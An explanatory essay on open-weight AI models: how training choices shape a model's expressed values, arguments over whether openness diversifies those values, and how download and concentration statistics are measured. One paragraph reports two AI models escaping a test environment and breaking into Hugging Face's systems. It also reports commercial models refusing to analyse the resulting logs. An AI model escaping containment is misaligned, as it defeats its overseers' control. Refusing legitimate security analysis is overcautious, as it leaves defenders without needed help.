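# Who contributes to open AI models, and whose values the models express

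## What open models are made of and where values enter

An open AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, adapt and republish. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that a computer adjusts during training. They determine what the trained model produces from a given input. Developers publish most open models on Hugging Face, the largest of the websites called model hubs. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) puts the number there at more than two million.

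Many of these are chat models, which answer questions about subjects such as politics and religion and refuse some requests. A model's expressed values are the regular patterns in what it endorses, refuses, omits or favours, whether or not the model believes anything. Publishing the weights might widen the range of values available, since anyone can alter a model they have downloaded. It might also spread a narrow range further, since most people who make an open model start from someone else's. Which happens depends a good deal on the stage at which values enter a model and who works on that stage.

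Few makers publish enough to show this. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, does. Ai2 promised "full traceability back to training data" when it announced Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how they built the model, from the first web page to the last round of training. Stronger open models have appeared since, but hardly any are documented as completely.

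### From web crawl to base model

The raw material is mostly Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a nonprofit copies and gives away. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from it. They removed sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, pages that were too short or too repetitive, and pages that a language detector did not label as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Dropping the other languages is an ordinary engineering choice, but it determines before training begins that most of what the model learns about family, God and the state will come from people writing in English.

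Next the team scored the remaining pages for quality, using a small classifier trained on examples of good and bad text. The good examples came from three collections of chatbot conversations and from ELI5, a set of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The bad ones were a sample of general web text. A page therefore scores well if its wording resembles a chatbot's reply or a Reddit explanation, and the score determines how often the page appears in training. In one curve the team shows, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. A sermon or a transcript of village elders could easily score near the bottom because of its wording, even if nobody objected to its content.

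The team also used benchmarks to decide how much of each topic to include. They trained a large number of tiny models, each on a different blend of 24 topics, and used the test results to pick the blend with the best predicted average score. That blend had a much larger share of science and software than the web does, and the finished base model's general knowledge suffered slightly. When the team used tests that emphasized question answering, mathematics or coding instead, the procedure produced a different blend each time, so whoever chooses the tests also indirectly chooses what the model trains on.

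The next step is pretraining, in which the computer predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text. Attitudes that are common in the text become likely continuations, while attitudes that the filters removed do not, even though the formula has no term for values. The team repeated this process over 5.5 trillion tokens for the 32-billion-parameter version.

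The next training stage was shorter and used 100 billion tokens of higher-quality data. About a seventh of this data consisted of instructions and worked reasoning, some of which was generated by Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. So even the base model, from which all later versions are built, was trained on more than web text.

The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Base-model training used more than 90% of the computing. The total cost is well below that of the largest models but far more than a hobbyist could afford, which is why so few people take part in the decisions described so far.

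### Instructions, refusals and preferences

A base model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Its makers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In this case, the dataset pairs requests with good answers.

Some of the answers used to train Olmo 3 came from other companies' models. For the version that reasons at length before replying, the team had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answer the general chat and safety prompts. For the plain chat version, they replaced older answers with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and it can pass on values as well as skills. Ettinger and colleagues evidently thought so, because they deleted examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". They list no filter for any other country's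 political values. The filter may be a sensible precaution, but an American institute chose it, and a team elsewhere might have chosen different ones.

Models also learn what to refuse from this data. Of the 2.15 million prompts for the chat version, about 110,000, or 5%, come from three safety collections, which mix requests that a model ought to refuse with harmless ones that look suspicious. The people who compiled those collections decided which requests were which. Ai2's own safety tests show how much this sort of training matters. After instruction training, the large chat version scored 92.1 and the reasoning version 64.8, though both were built from the same base model.

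In preference training, developers take two answers to one prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the weights to make it more probable relative to the other. Many companies pay people to do the marking. Ettinger and colleagues mostly marked answers by a rule, without comparing them. The preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller. The team had found that imitating the larger model's answers made Olmo 3 worse at this stage, while contrasting them with poor answers made it better. They wanted to strengthen its reasoning, but the 200,000 prompts for the reasoning version included about 40,000 from real users' chats and nearly 12,000 about safety. For those prompts too, "better" meant whatever the larger Qwen model tends to write and the smaller one doesn't. For the chat version, they added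 pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

Human taste did influence the result. Longer answers tend to win such comparisons, so for chat prompts the team capped the difference in length at 100 tokens. Mathematics scores fell at first, but the team kept the cap because staff who tried both versions nearly always preferred the terser one.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a checking program or another language model scores them. This stage can change a model's values unintentionally. Ai2 later ran it about three times as long for the large reasoning version, and the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, not safety, though the general chat may have included some sensitive requests.

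### Release, and what other people do next

The maker then uploads the weights to a hub and chooses what else to publish. Ai2 published the base model, the finished models and copies saved during training. Alibaba never released the base version of Qwen3 32B, so anyone adapting that model starts from a version that already has the company's refusals and preferences trained in.

The maker also picks a licence, which some companies use to restrict what people may do with the model. In a talk included in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), Gabriel Toscano of Duke University looked at about 20,000 Hugging Face models labelled "open". Nearly 60% had no licence. Among the custom licences, Toscano pointed to one from Qwen that restricts products with over 100 million users and to DeepSeek's acceptable-use policy, which is on an external page and can change after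 someone downloads the model.

From this stage on, people outside the original developer make the decisions. Anyone with a modest budget can fine-tune the model again, and training it on conversations in which every request gets an answer will probably make it refuse much less. The cheapest way to fine-tune is with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that leaves the original weights unchanged. The common kind, LoRA, uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are long, thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or one for every 256 in W. Because adapters are so small, thousands of volunteers could take part after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, and many of them made adapters for a single artistic style.

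Repackagers compress other people's models, typically by storing each weight with fewer digits, or convert them to a format that runs on a laptop. They seldom try to change what a model expresses, but they choose which models, and which versions of them, ordinary users find ready to run. Longpre and colleagues attribute over 22% of recent downloads to three such groups.

### Open weights and open source

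All of the models above are open-weight: the trained parameters are there to download. Open-source is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that has looked after the definition of open-source software since 1998, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It starts from four freedoms, to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make these real, a developer must release three things:

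- the parameters;
- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the model;
- enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The third is the most demanding. It covers where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and how it was labelled, and it includes a list of any data that is public or for sale.

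The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI does not require developers to release all their training data. Critics say this concedes too much, because nobody can fully reproduce or inspect a model without its data. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisation replies that medical records and some Indigenous knowledge cannot legally be shared, that the law often permits training on a text but not redistributing it, and that requiring full release would therefore confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The compromise is more useful for studying values than one might expect, because a good description of the data would reveal an English-only filter or a rule for choosing the preferred answer, though it would not let anyone count how often the data take one side of an argument.

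When volunteers tested the definition on a set of models, five passed, including Ai2's earlier OLMo and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The organisation stresses that these results are not certifications.

A researcher who has only a model's weights can measure what the model refuses and train it to refuse less. But they cannot trace a refusal to its source, which could be web pages missing from the training data, a safety dataset, or another model that wrote the training answers.

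Researchers can answer such questions when they have the training data. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes a 2026 study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, who wanted to know where a model's grasp of people's feelings, intentions and everyday moral choices comes from. They sampled 5.68 million documents from Olmo 3's training data and estimated how much each had influenced the model's answers on four benchmarks. Stories and personal exchanges had an unusually large influence on the social benchmark. As a check, they made the model unlearn the most influential literary texts, and its social score fell further than when they removed random texts from the same category. The study concerns an ability more than a value, but its method would also work for values. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) studies values directly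 by counting left- and right-leaning documents. Of the three models in that study, only Olmo 3 came with the data from its later training stages.

Even with Olmo 3, researchers cannot always trace a behavior to its original source. DeepSeek R1, the Qwen models and GPT-4.1 generated or judged much of its later training data, and the developers of those models have not published their training data. A researcher who traces one of Olmo 3's behaviors to an answer from DeepSeek R1 therefore cannot look for its source in R1's training data.

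### The fall in disclosure

Models that allow such tracing make up a shrinking share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face for each week from June 2020 to August 2025. This gave them 2,875 models, which account for about half of all downloads. They paid trained annotators to record what each model's maker had disclosed.

| Share of downloads (%) | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
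|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Not disclosed | 9.8 | 23.4 | 31.6 | 43.1 |

In 2025, models with undisclosed training data overtook those with available training data for the first time. Companies becoming more secretive does not explain the whole drop in data availability.

Before late 2022, about three quarters of downloads went to small text encoders such as Google's BERT, which turn text into numbers for search and sorting and learned from well-known public sources. Much of that share has since gone to models built on diffusion, the technique behind Stable Diffusion, which grew from 0.1% of downloads to 19.5% by 2025, and to audio models, which grew from 1.0% to 9.2%. Text generators had about a fifth of downloads at both dates. Uploads by private individuals have also grown,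 and a hobbyist may leave the data field blank through neglect. On the other hand, treating the 39.8% as the share of open-source models would overstate that share, because available data is only one of the Open Source Initiative's conditions. Nearly a third of downloads in 2025 went to models without a documented licence.

More recently, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen prominent releases as of August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the definition requires. (Mozilla prints the ten points of the older software definition next to this result, but the data requirement is in the AI definition.) Neglect is a poor excuse for this omission in such prominent releases. The sixteen are a selection, however, and the same publication praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model with its data and training code. Ai2 has also continued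 to release fully open models. Its *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, presents five fully open base models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the size of the larger Olmo 3.

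## The argument that openness diversifies values

In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that people need many different AI assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of the press" (transcribed in Belshaw 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He expects nearly all information to reach people through such assistants before long. If a handful of American and Chinese companies own them, he argued, everyone gets those companies' biases, and "there is no such thing as an unbiased AI system". He proposes an open base model. Most countries cannot afford to build a competitive model themselves, but a government, company or charity can fine-tune an open one for the people it serves. Fine-tuning requires the model's weights to be open, but not its training data.

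### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Openness lets more people, and other people, contribute to AI models than closed development does.
2. Those people hold different values from the leading labs.
3. Their contributions change the values that models express.
4. People use the changed models enough to matter.

If all four are true, widely used models express more diverse values than they would without openness.

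Supporters of open models tend to stress that openness lets more people contribute. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the country should "enable access for many people to contribute". In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he wrote that tools should be open to "the many languages and perspectives needed to drive safe innovation". In a later interview with Turing Post, he predicted that the number of people who train, fine-tune or optimize models would grow from a few million to tens of millions, perhaps 100 million.

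Mozilla makes its case with examples of people whom companies had little reason to serve. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones, without a signal, to diagnose diseased cassava leaves. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that "none of them asked permission." These examples show new contributors with their own priorities, but they give little support to the third premise, because a model that recognizes speech or leaf disease has little occasion to express a view on religion or politics.

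*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the most careful version of the argument. It says closed models "implicitly impose a monolithic view" because each model's developer alone decides what it may say, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can change those limits. Open models therefore "may yield more diverse downstream model behavior", though the paper describes the benefits as theoretical and calls for research to test them. The paper's 25 authors include people from Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla's AI company and the Open Source Initiative, all of which have a stake in open models.

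Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute models "steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run". But this group includes both people who retrain models and people who only repackage them. Repackaging supports the first and fourth premises but rarely the third.

### Rival makers

A second argument for the same conclusion, which does not depend on a community, is that makers in different countries release base models with different values and people choose between them.

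Delangue has both welcomed and worried about this. In ITdaily's *Hugging Face concerned about ‘censored’ Chinese open source models*, he warns that a dominant China could spread "certain cultural aspects that the Western world may not want to see spread". The article's example is DeepSeek's model, which will write a history of the 1980s but stops at the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Delangue wants AI to spread among all countries. Hugging Face (2025) also told the US government that good policy can keep AI development "aligned with American values", which is a common thing to tell an American government but fits awkwardly with the case for diversity.

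A choice of makers can matter in practice. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026) recounts that commercial American models refused to analyse the logs because they contained working attack code. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own machines. An American open model running locally might also have done the job, so the episode doesn't necessarily show a difference between countries.

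Closed models from different countries could also differ, but access to them can be cut off. Maddyness reported a similar speech by LeCun in Paris alongside news of a decision that had suspended foreign users' access to some of Anthropic's tools. Nobody can suspend access to weights that people have already downloaded. Openness may also produce more rivals, because makers can learn from each other's releases. Delangue attributes China's success to its labs building on each other's work, while American labs are "building in silos". But this borrowing may also make the labs' models more alike.

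### Dependence on a few firms

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, examine the existing models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power needed to make a model. They grant that openness brings some transparency and lets people reuse and extend what others have made, but conclude that "openness alone does not perturb the concentration of power in AI", and that large companies often use talk of openness to increase their power. They add that large companies also co-opted many open-source software projects.

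If they are right, openness mostly lets people contribute at the last stage, after a few firms have made the expensive decisions. Olmo 3 is consistent with this. Even Ai2 relied on other companies' models for much of its later training data, so a hobbyist who fine-tunes Olmo 3 starts from a model already shaped by those models.

Widder and colleagues could be entirely right about power in the AI industry, and the values of its models could still diversify. A chip supplier has no obvious influence on a model's answers about divorce, except by limiting who can afford to train one. Control over base models and training data affects values much more directly.

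Kapoor and colleagues, who support open models, concede that these models probably won't make the markets for computing and hardware less concentrated. They estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Their claim is about what happens after training, when people who could never pay that sum adapt the models.

The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organisations, accepts that "core decisions about training data, model objectives, architecture, and evaluation" usually stay with a model's original maker. In response, it launched Project Tapestry in 2026, with Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. Each partner would train on its own data with its own machines and share only the resulting parameters, which the project would combine into one global model. This would let many more people influence the base model, which partners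 could then fine-tune to suit their own laws and values.

It would also bring open AI closer to Wikipedia, which LeCun has used as a comparison, according to The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward*. The comparison is weak at present because an edit to a Wikipedia article changes it for every reader, while someone who fine-tunes an open model changes only a copy and then has to persuade people to use it.

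### Monoculture

Another objection is that Tapestry's partners would all build on the same base, as would LeCun's diverse assistants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even when that algorithm is better than anything it replaces.

In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If each uses its own recruiter, the second firm often gets its recruiter's first choice, which under the model's assumptions tends to be a better hire than a second choice.

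Let U(A) and U(H) be the expected value of the first firm's hire using the algorithm or a human recruiter. Let U(A,H) be the value of the second firm's hire when the first used the algorithm and the second a recruiter, and so on. Now pick an accuracy for the algorithm at which a firm whose rival uses it has no preference either way:

U(A) + U(A,A) = U(H) + U(H's pick after the algorithm), that is, U(H) + U(A,H).

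The left side is the total value of both hires when both firms use the algorithm. When both use recruiters, the total is U(H) + U(H,H). This is larger because a less accurate first firm leaves better candidates for the second, which makes U(H,H) greater than U(A,H). If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm will strictly prefer it, although together they would still hire better people without it.

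This result is about the quality of decisions rather than values, but the way individually sensible choices can remove useful variety applies to values too. LeCun's own speech contains the worrying premise that "in the end, people will just use the best system that's around." How much the variety is worth depends on the setting. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

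Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) come closer to the case of open models in *Picking on the Same Person*, because they study what happens when systems share only some of their parts. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. Suppose two systems each fail 10% of people. If the failures were independent, both systems would fail the same 1% of people, so if they actually fail the same 5%, the ratio is 5.

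The researchers first trained simple models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records generally had more overlapping failures than models trained on separate samples. Sharing a base model gave mixed results. On photographs, failures overlapped more among models trained from scratch than among models built on a shared base, the opposite of what the researchers expected. On text, overlap was highest when they left the base unchanged and trained only a final layer. A method that altered less than 0.1% of the base's parameters produced about as much overlap as one that altered them all.

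Sharing a base doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, and a small adjustment may diversify models as much as a large one. But the experiments tested classifiers from before the chatbot era and counted mistakes, not opinions. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues later argued that open models should reduce the harms of monoculture because they are easy to customize.

### Three senses of diversity

Some of this disagreement exists because people use "diversity" in different senses. The simplest is diversity across models, which is how much the models' expressed values differ when each model is counted once.

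Another is diversity within one model's answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms. Take the question of whether adults should house their ageing parents:

- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out every reasonable answer, meaning answers with some evidence behind them or the support of a sizeable part of the population.
- A steerable model answers faithfully from whichever perspective the user requests, such as a Confucian one.
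- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70% of that population would say yes, so does the model, 70% of the time.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this scheme as an alternative to a "Silicon Valley default". A single model of this kind could address part of LeCun's worry even if everyone used it. But someone, probably the model's maker, would still have to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives to allow and which population to copy. Models can also repeat themselves and resemble one another at the same time, which is why *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measures the two kinds of sameness separately.

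The third sense weights models by use. If ten models are split evenly between two value profiles, their diversity depends on whether the shares are counted by model or by use. A common diversity score is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, which is the chance that two random draws have different profiles. When each model counts equally, each profile has a share of one half, so the score is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.50, the highest possible with two profiles. If one profile gets 95% of use, the score weighted by use is 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.095, though the models are the same.

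If volunteers added 90 more models, 45 with each profile, and nobody used them, neither score would change. If the less popular profile's share of use rose from 5% to 20%, the weighted score would rise to 0.32. The score doesn't measure how many questions the profiles disagree about or where each profile is used. A profile with 5% of use worldwide might be the one that nearly everybody in a small country uses. LeCun talks about serving particular populations, so a supporter could reasonably call that enough diversity.

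### What would count against it

The claim that openness brings in more and different people would be hard to defend if most work on popular open models came from the leading firms, or from people much like their staff. Counting contributors can mislead, because closed developers also hire many people to rate model outputs, so it also matters whether contributors get to decide anything.

It is harder to establish whether contributors hold different values from lab staff. The best evidence that they don't would be similar answers from both groups to a survey of moral and political questions. Nationality is a poor substitute for survey answers, since *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that preferences vary widely within each country.

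Researchers can test whether contributions change expressed values by putting the same questions to a base model and its derivatives. Near-identical answers would count against the premise. Large changes in the same direction would also count against it, in a way. If most fine-tuned models only refused less, for example, they would differ from their base models but still resemble each other.

The premise about use is false if people mostly run the original releases, or copies that differ only in format. Having rival makers doesn't diversify values if their models give much the same answers, or if people almost always use models from one country. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, which is still some way from nearly all.

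The conclusion that openness diversifies values compares a world with open models to one without them. Even strong evidence that open models resemble each other wouldn't refute it, because critics would also need to show that people would have had at least as much variety with closed models alone.

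## How contribution and concentration are measured

The case for openness depends partly on how many people contribute to open models and how much people use those models. Nearly all the published numbers come from Hugging Face, but they vary widely. For example, estimates of Chinese makers' share of downloads include 17%, 41% and 56%. Most of that spread comes from decisions about which downloads to count and whom to credit for them.

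### What can be counted

Uploads are the easiest thing to count. They include everyone who publishes something, but an abandoned experiment counts as much as a model with millions of users. In Hugging Face's summer 2026 data, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Likes measure attention, and Hugging Face warns that they don't always reflect use. Anyone with an account can like a model that is too large to run on their computer.

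Counts of derivatives show whose models people build on, as long as uploaders fill in the field that names the base model. The totals also depend on what counts as a derivative. In spring 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, or over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. In its summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Unsloth was the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Unsloth repackages other makers' models, including Qwen's.

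Tokens served, the amount of text that models process for customers, are the closest measure of real use. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, has these figures only for its own customers. Longpre and colleagues examined the figures but decided against using them, partly because they overrepresent models that customers can't reach through another service.

Counting commits, the recorded changes to a project's files, is an imperfect way to measure who did the work. One commit may fix a spelling mistake while another adds the result of months of training, and a commit need not come from a person. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that AI agents started over 40% of the proposed code changes on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. The number of answers a person has rated for preference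 training would be a better measure of influence on a model's values than any of these counts. But few companies publish that number, and it doesn't show who wrote the raters' instructions.

A download means only that a computer fetched a file, but downloads have become the standard measure because every model on the hub has a count and the record goes back to 2020.

### Counting the whole hub

Longpre and colleagues aimed to cover every kind of open model, from chatbots to image generators. They started with Hugging Face's internal logs, which record at most one download per user per model per day. A script that fetches the same model every day therefore counts as 365 downloads a year, no matter how many times it fetches the model each day.

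They then dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on the site and removed only 2.4% of the downloads.

Longpre and colleagues counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. Without this rule, old models look far more popular than they are, because software keeps fetching them automatically. For example, an automatic test for vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads Meta's small OPT-125M, which hardly anyone uses for anything else. But the rule also excludes real use of older models, such as by a company that still relies on one from 2022. A later version of the paper tried a six-month limit and no limit. The six-month limit gave the same overall pattern with sharper recent shifts, whereas removing the limit filled the later years with old text and image encoders. Hugging Face cites a figure of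 about six weeks for the mean period of interest in a new model, so a one-year limit seems generous.

The team looked up each organisation's headquarters by hand to assign it a country. They labelled groups without a national base "international" or "online". They didn't try to locate individuals, to protect their privacy.

The last choice is whom to credit when someone downloads a derivative. The simple option is to credit the uploader. For its charts over time, the team instead traced each model back through its parents to one with no recorded parent, and credited that model's maker. If someone merged several models, the first one listed gets all the credit. If the uploader left the parent field blank, the uploader gets the credit.

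A country's apparent contribution can change greatly depending on whether downloads are credited to the uploader or the original maker. Germany has 0.4% of recent downloads in the table that credits uploaders, but it is one of the prominent contributors in the chart that credits original makers, probably because so many image models descend from Stable Diffusion, which a Munich research group helped to create. Crediting uploaders makes sense for finding out who takes part, but crediting original makers is usually better for finding out whose values are in the models people run, because a compressed copy of Qwen should answer much as Qwen does.

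### Counting the leading language models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers the narrower question of whose language models the rest of the field builds on. It tracks about 1,500 prominent text-to-text models released since ChatGPT. It leaves out image generators and small text encoders, which can dominate download counts without much influence on the technology.

They define a download more loosely, counting every request for a model's files, including repeat requests from the same user. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures for six leading makers up to July 2025. Since then, they have used a program to record every public model's download total each day.

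The older download figures exclude days with abnormal spikes, but the figures from August 2025 onwards are unfiltered. This affects comparisons because makers differ in how much of their total is recent. About 65% of Qwen's 942 million downloads came after the end of August 2025, compared with 32% of the 476 million for Meta's Llama. If automated spikes are as common now as before, the uneven cleaning favours Qwen.

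Lambert and Brand credit each model to China, the United States or Europe, based on where its maker is headquartered. The regional totals therefore exclude Korean models, although three trended on Hugging Face at the same time in February 2026. A few assignments are debatable. They count AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, as American, and Hugging Face, which has its main office in New York, as European.

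The paper identifies derivatives by the base-model field and counts only those that have more than five downloads and whose base is on its list. It excludes copies that repackagers have only converted to run on ordinary computers. Even with these filters, there is an odd jump in June 2024, which the paper attributes mostly to spam.

They also propose a measure that compares each model's downloads with a target for its size and age, which produces a rather different ranking. Two large American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, reached 17 to 20 times their target, while China's DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. Models under 10 billion parameters get about three quarters of all downloads, so a maker with many small models does well on raw totals even if its large ones miss their targets.

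### Why China's share ranges from 17% to 56%

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* also reports 44.2%, from a country table it credits to the same project as the 17.1% figure.

| Source | Period | What counts as a download | China's share of what | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Aug 2024 to Aug 2025 | One per user, model and day | All downloads of new models | 17.1% |
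| The Decoder | 2025 | Apparently every download | All downloads of new models | 44.2% |
| Hugging Face | Feb 2025 to Feb 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | Nov 2023 to Mar 2026 | Every request | Language models from China, the US and Europe | 56% |

A country's measured share of downloads depends most on how one treats users and groups with no assigned country. In the table by Longpre and colleagues, unaffiliated users have 33.8% of downloads, international or online groups 23.8%, China 17.1% and the United States 15.8%. Excluding the first two categories leaves 42.4% of downloads, of which China has 40% and the United States 37%. If only China, the United States and Europe are counted, China has 45%.

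Counting repeated downloads also changes the measured shares. The Decoder's table implies about 6.1 billion downloads in 2025, nearly three times the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues counted over five years. The table therefore almost certainly comes from the project's public dashboard, which uses Hugging Face's public counts and has no limit of one download per day. The team describes the dashboard's results as "slightly different", but unaffiliated users' share there is 13.9% instead of 33.8%. This is probably because automated systems download famous makers' models repeatedly, while a person who wants a hobbyist's adapter downloads it once.

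Among China, the United States and Europe, the split in the dashboard's table is 56%, 36% and 8%. The totals in Lambert and Brand are 1.15 billion, 723 million and 163 million downloads, which give almost exactly the same percentages. The match is partly luck, because their totals include a period when China had few downloads. For the twelve months to March 2026, China's share in their data is 62%. Restricting the count to language models probably raises China's share, since Qwen and DeepSeek are strongest there.

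Hugging Face published the 41% without explaining how it was calculated. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period it covers and an American share of 36.5%. The Hugging Face report also gives independent developers 39% of downloads in 2025. Those three shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't all refer to the same set of downloads. The 41% probably leaves out downloads not attributed to any country, because leaving them out of the table by Longpre and colleagues gives nearly the same pair of figures, 40% and 37%. The two periods overlap by only about six months, so the match could be a coincidence. The gap between 41% and 17.1% is not a disagreement between rival teams, since all four people who wrote the Hugging Face report also co-wrote the nine-author paper that gives 17.1%.

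The 17.1% omits Chinese models that people downloaded from an account other than the original maker's. One repackaged copy of Alibaba's video generator Wan 2.1 alone had 1.2% of downloads. China's share of the models that people run is therefore higher than 17.1%, though nobody has published a figure for the period since August 2025 that both credits original makers and counts each user once a day.

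### Two measures of concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of squared shares that the usual diversity score subtracts from 1:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

The sum of squared market shares is 1 when one supplier has the whole market and 0.01 when a hundred suppliers have equal shares. Squaring gives large shares disproportionate weight, so the result depends on what one counts as a single supplier.

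The country table by Longpre and colleagues shows how much. If unaffiliated users count as one country and international or online groups as another, the index is

0.338² + 0.238² + 0.171² + 0.158² + 0.036² + 0.034² + … ≈ 0.23,

which is about what four or five equal countries would give. But the first two terms stand for a great many people and groups in many places. If each is too small to matter, those terms disappear and the index falls to 0.06, equivalent to about 17 equal countries. The true value depends on where these people live. In the extreme case that all of them were in China, it would be 0.59.

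Longpre and colleagues define the index without saying how their national version handles the two groups. Their table and chart show each group alongside the countries, which suggests that they count each group as a single country. If so, measured national concentration could rise simply because many new hobbyists from all over the world joined.

They also report the Gini coefficient, which economists use mostly for incomes. It takes the average gap between all pairs of suppliers and divides it by twice the average supplier's downloads:

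G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

Here xᵢ is the number of downloads for supplier i, n is the number of suppliers and x̄ is the average number of downloads per supplier. The result is 0 if all suppliers have the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one of many suppliers has all the downloads.

The Gini coefficient and the HHI can give opposite impressions. 华尔街见闻 reports that 1.5% of the model repositories on Hugging Face had 99.2% of downloads in summer 2026. That alone puts the Gini coefficient at 0.977 or higher, which is extreme inequality. Yet 1.5% of 2.96 million is about 44,000 repositories, and if they shared the downloads equally, the HHI would be about 0.00002. Their real shares are unequal, which raises the HHI, but a market can easily have thousands of active competitors alongside a huge number of barely used models. Removing the barely used models, as Longpre and colleagues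 did with those under 200 downloads, lowers the Gini coefficient but barely changes the HHI.

Some simpler statistics about concentration don't agree either. Hugging Face reports that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. The study by Longpre and colleagues attributes the same percentage to the 2,875 models that appeared in any weekly top 200, so Hugging Face's figure of 200 looks like a mistake. That study also found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads by August 2025, while the summer 2026 figures imply only about 426,000. A model's lifetime downloads can't fall, so the two counts must follow different rules, unless several hundred thousand models are no longer on the site.

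### Missing downloads and interested parties

Automated systems inflate some download counts. Others understate use, because a company can download a model once, install it on its own servers and use it to answer millions of questions. Cloud services also keep copies for their customers. The undercount is probably worst for the large models that few people can run at home.

People also get models from other hubs. Lambert and Brand name ModelScope, which Alibaba launched in China. Leaving out ModelScope probably understates the use of Chinese models inside China, where many developers have reason to prefer that hub. The historical record is also missing models that were no longer public when Longpre and colleagues collected their data.

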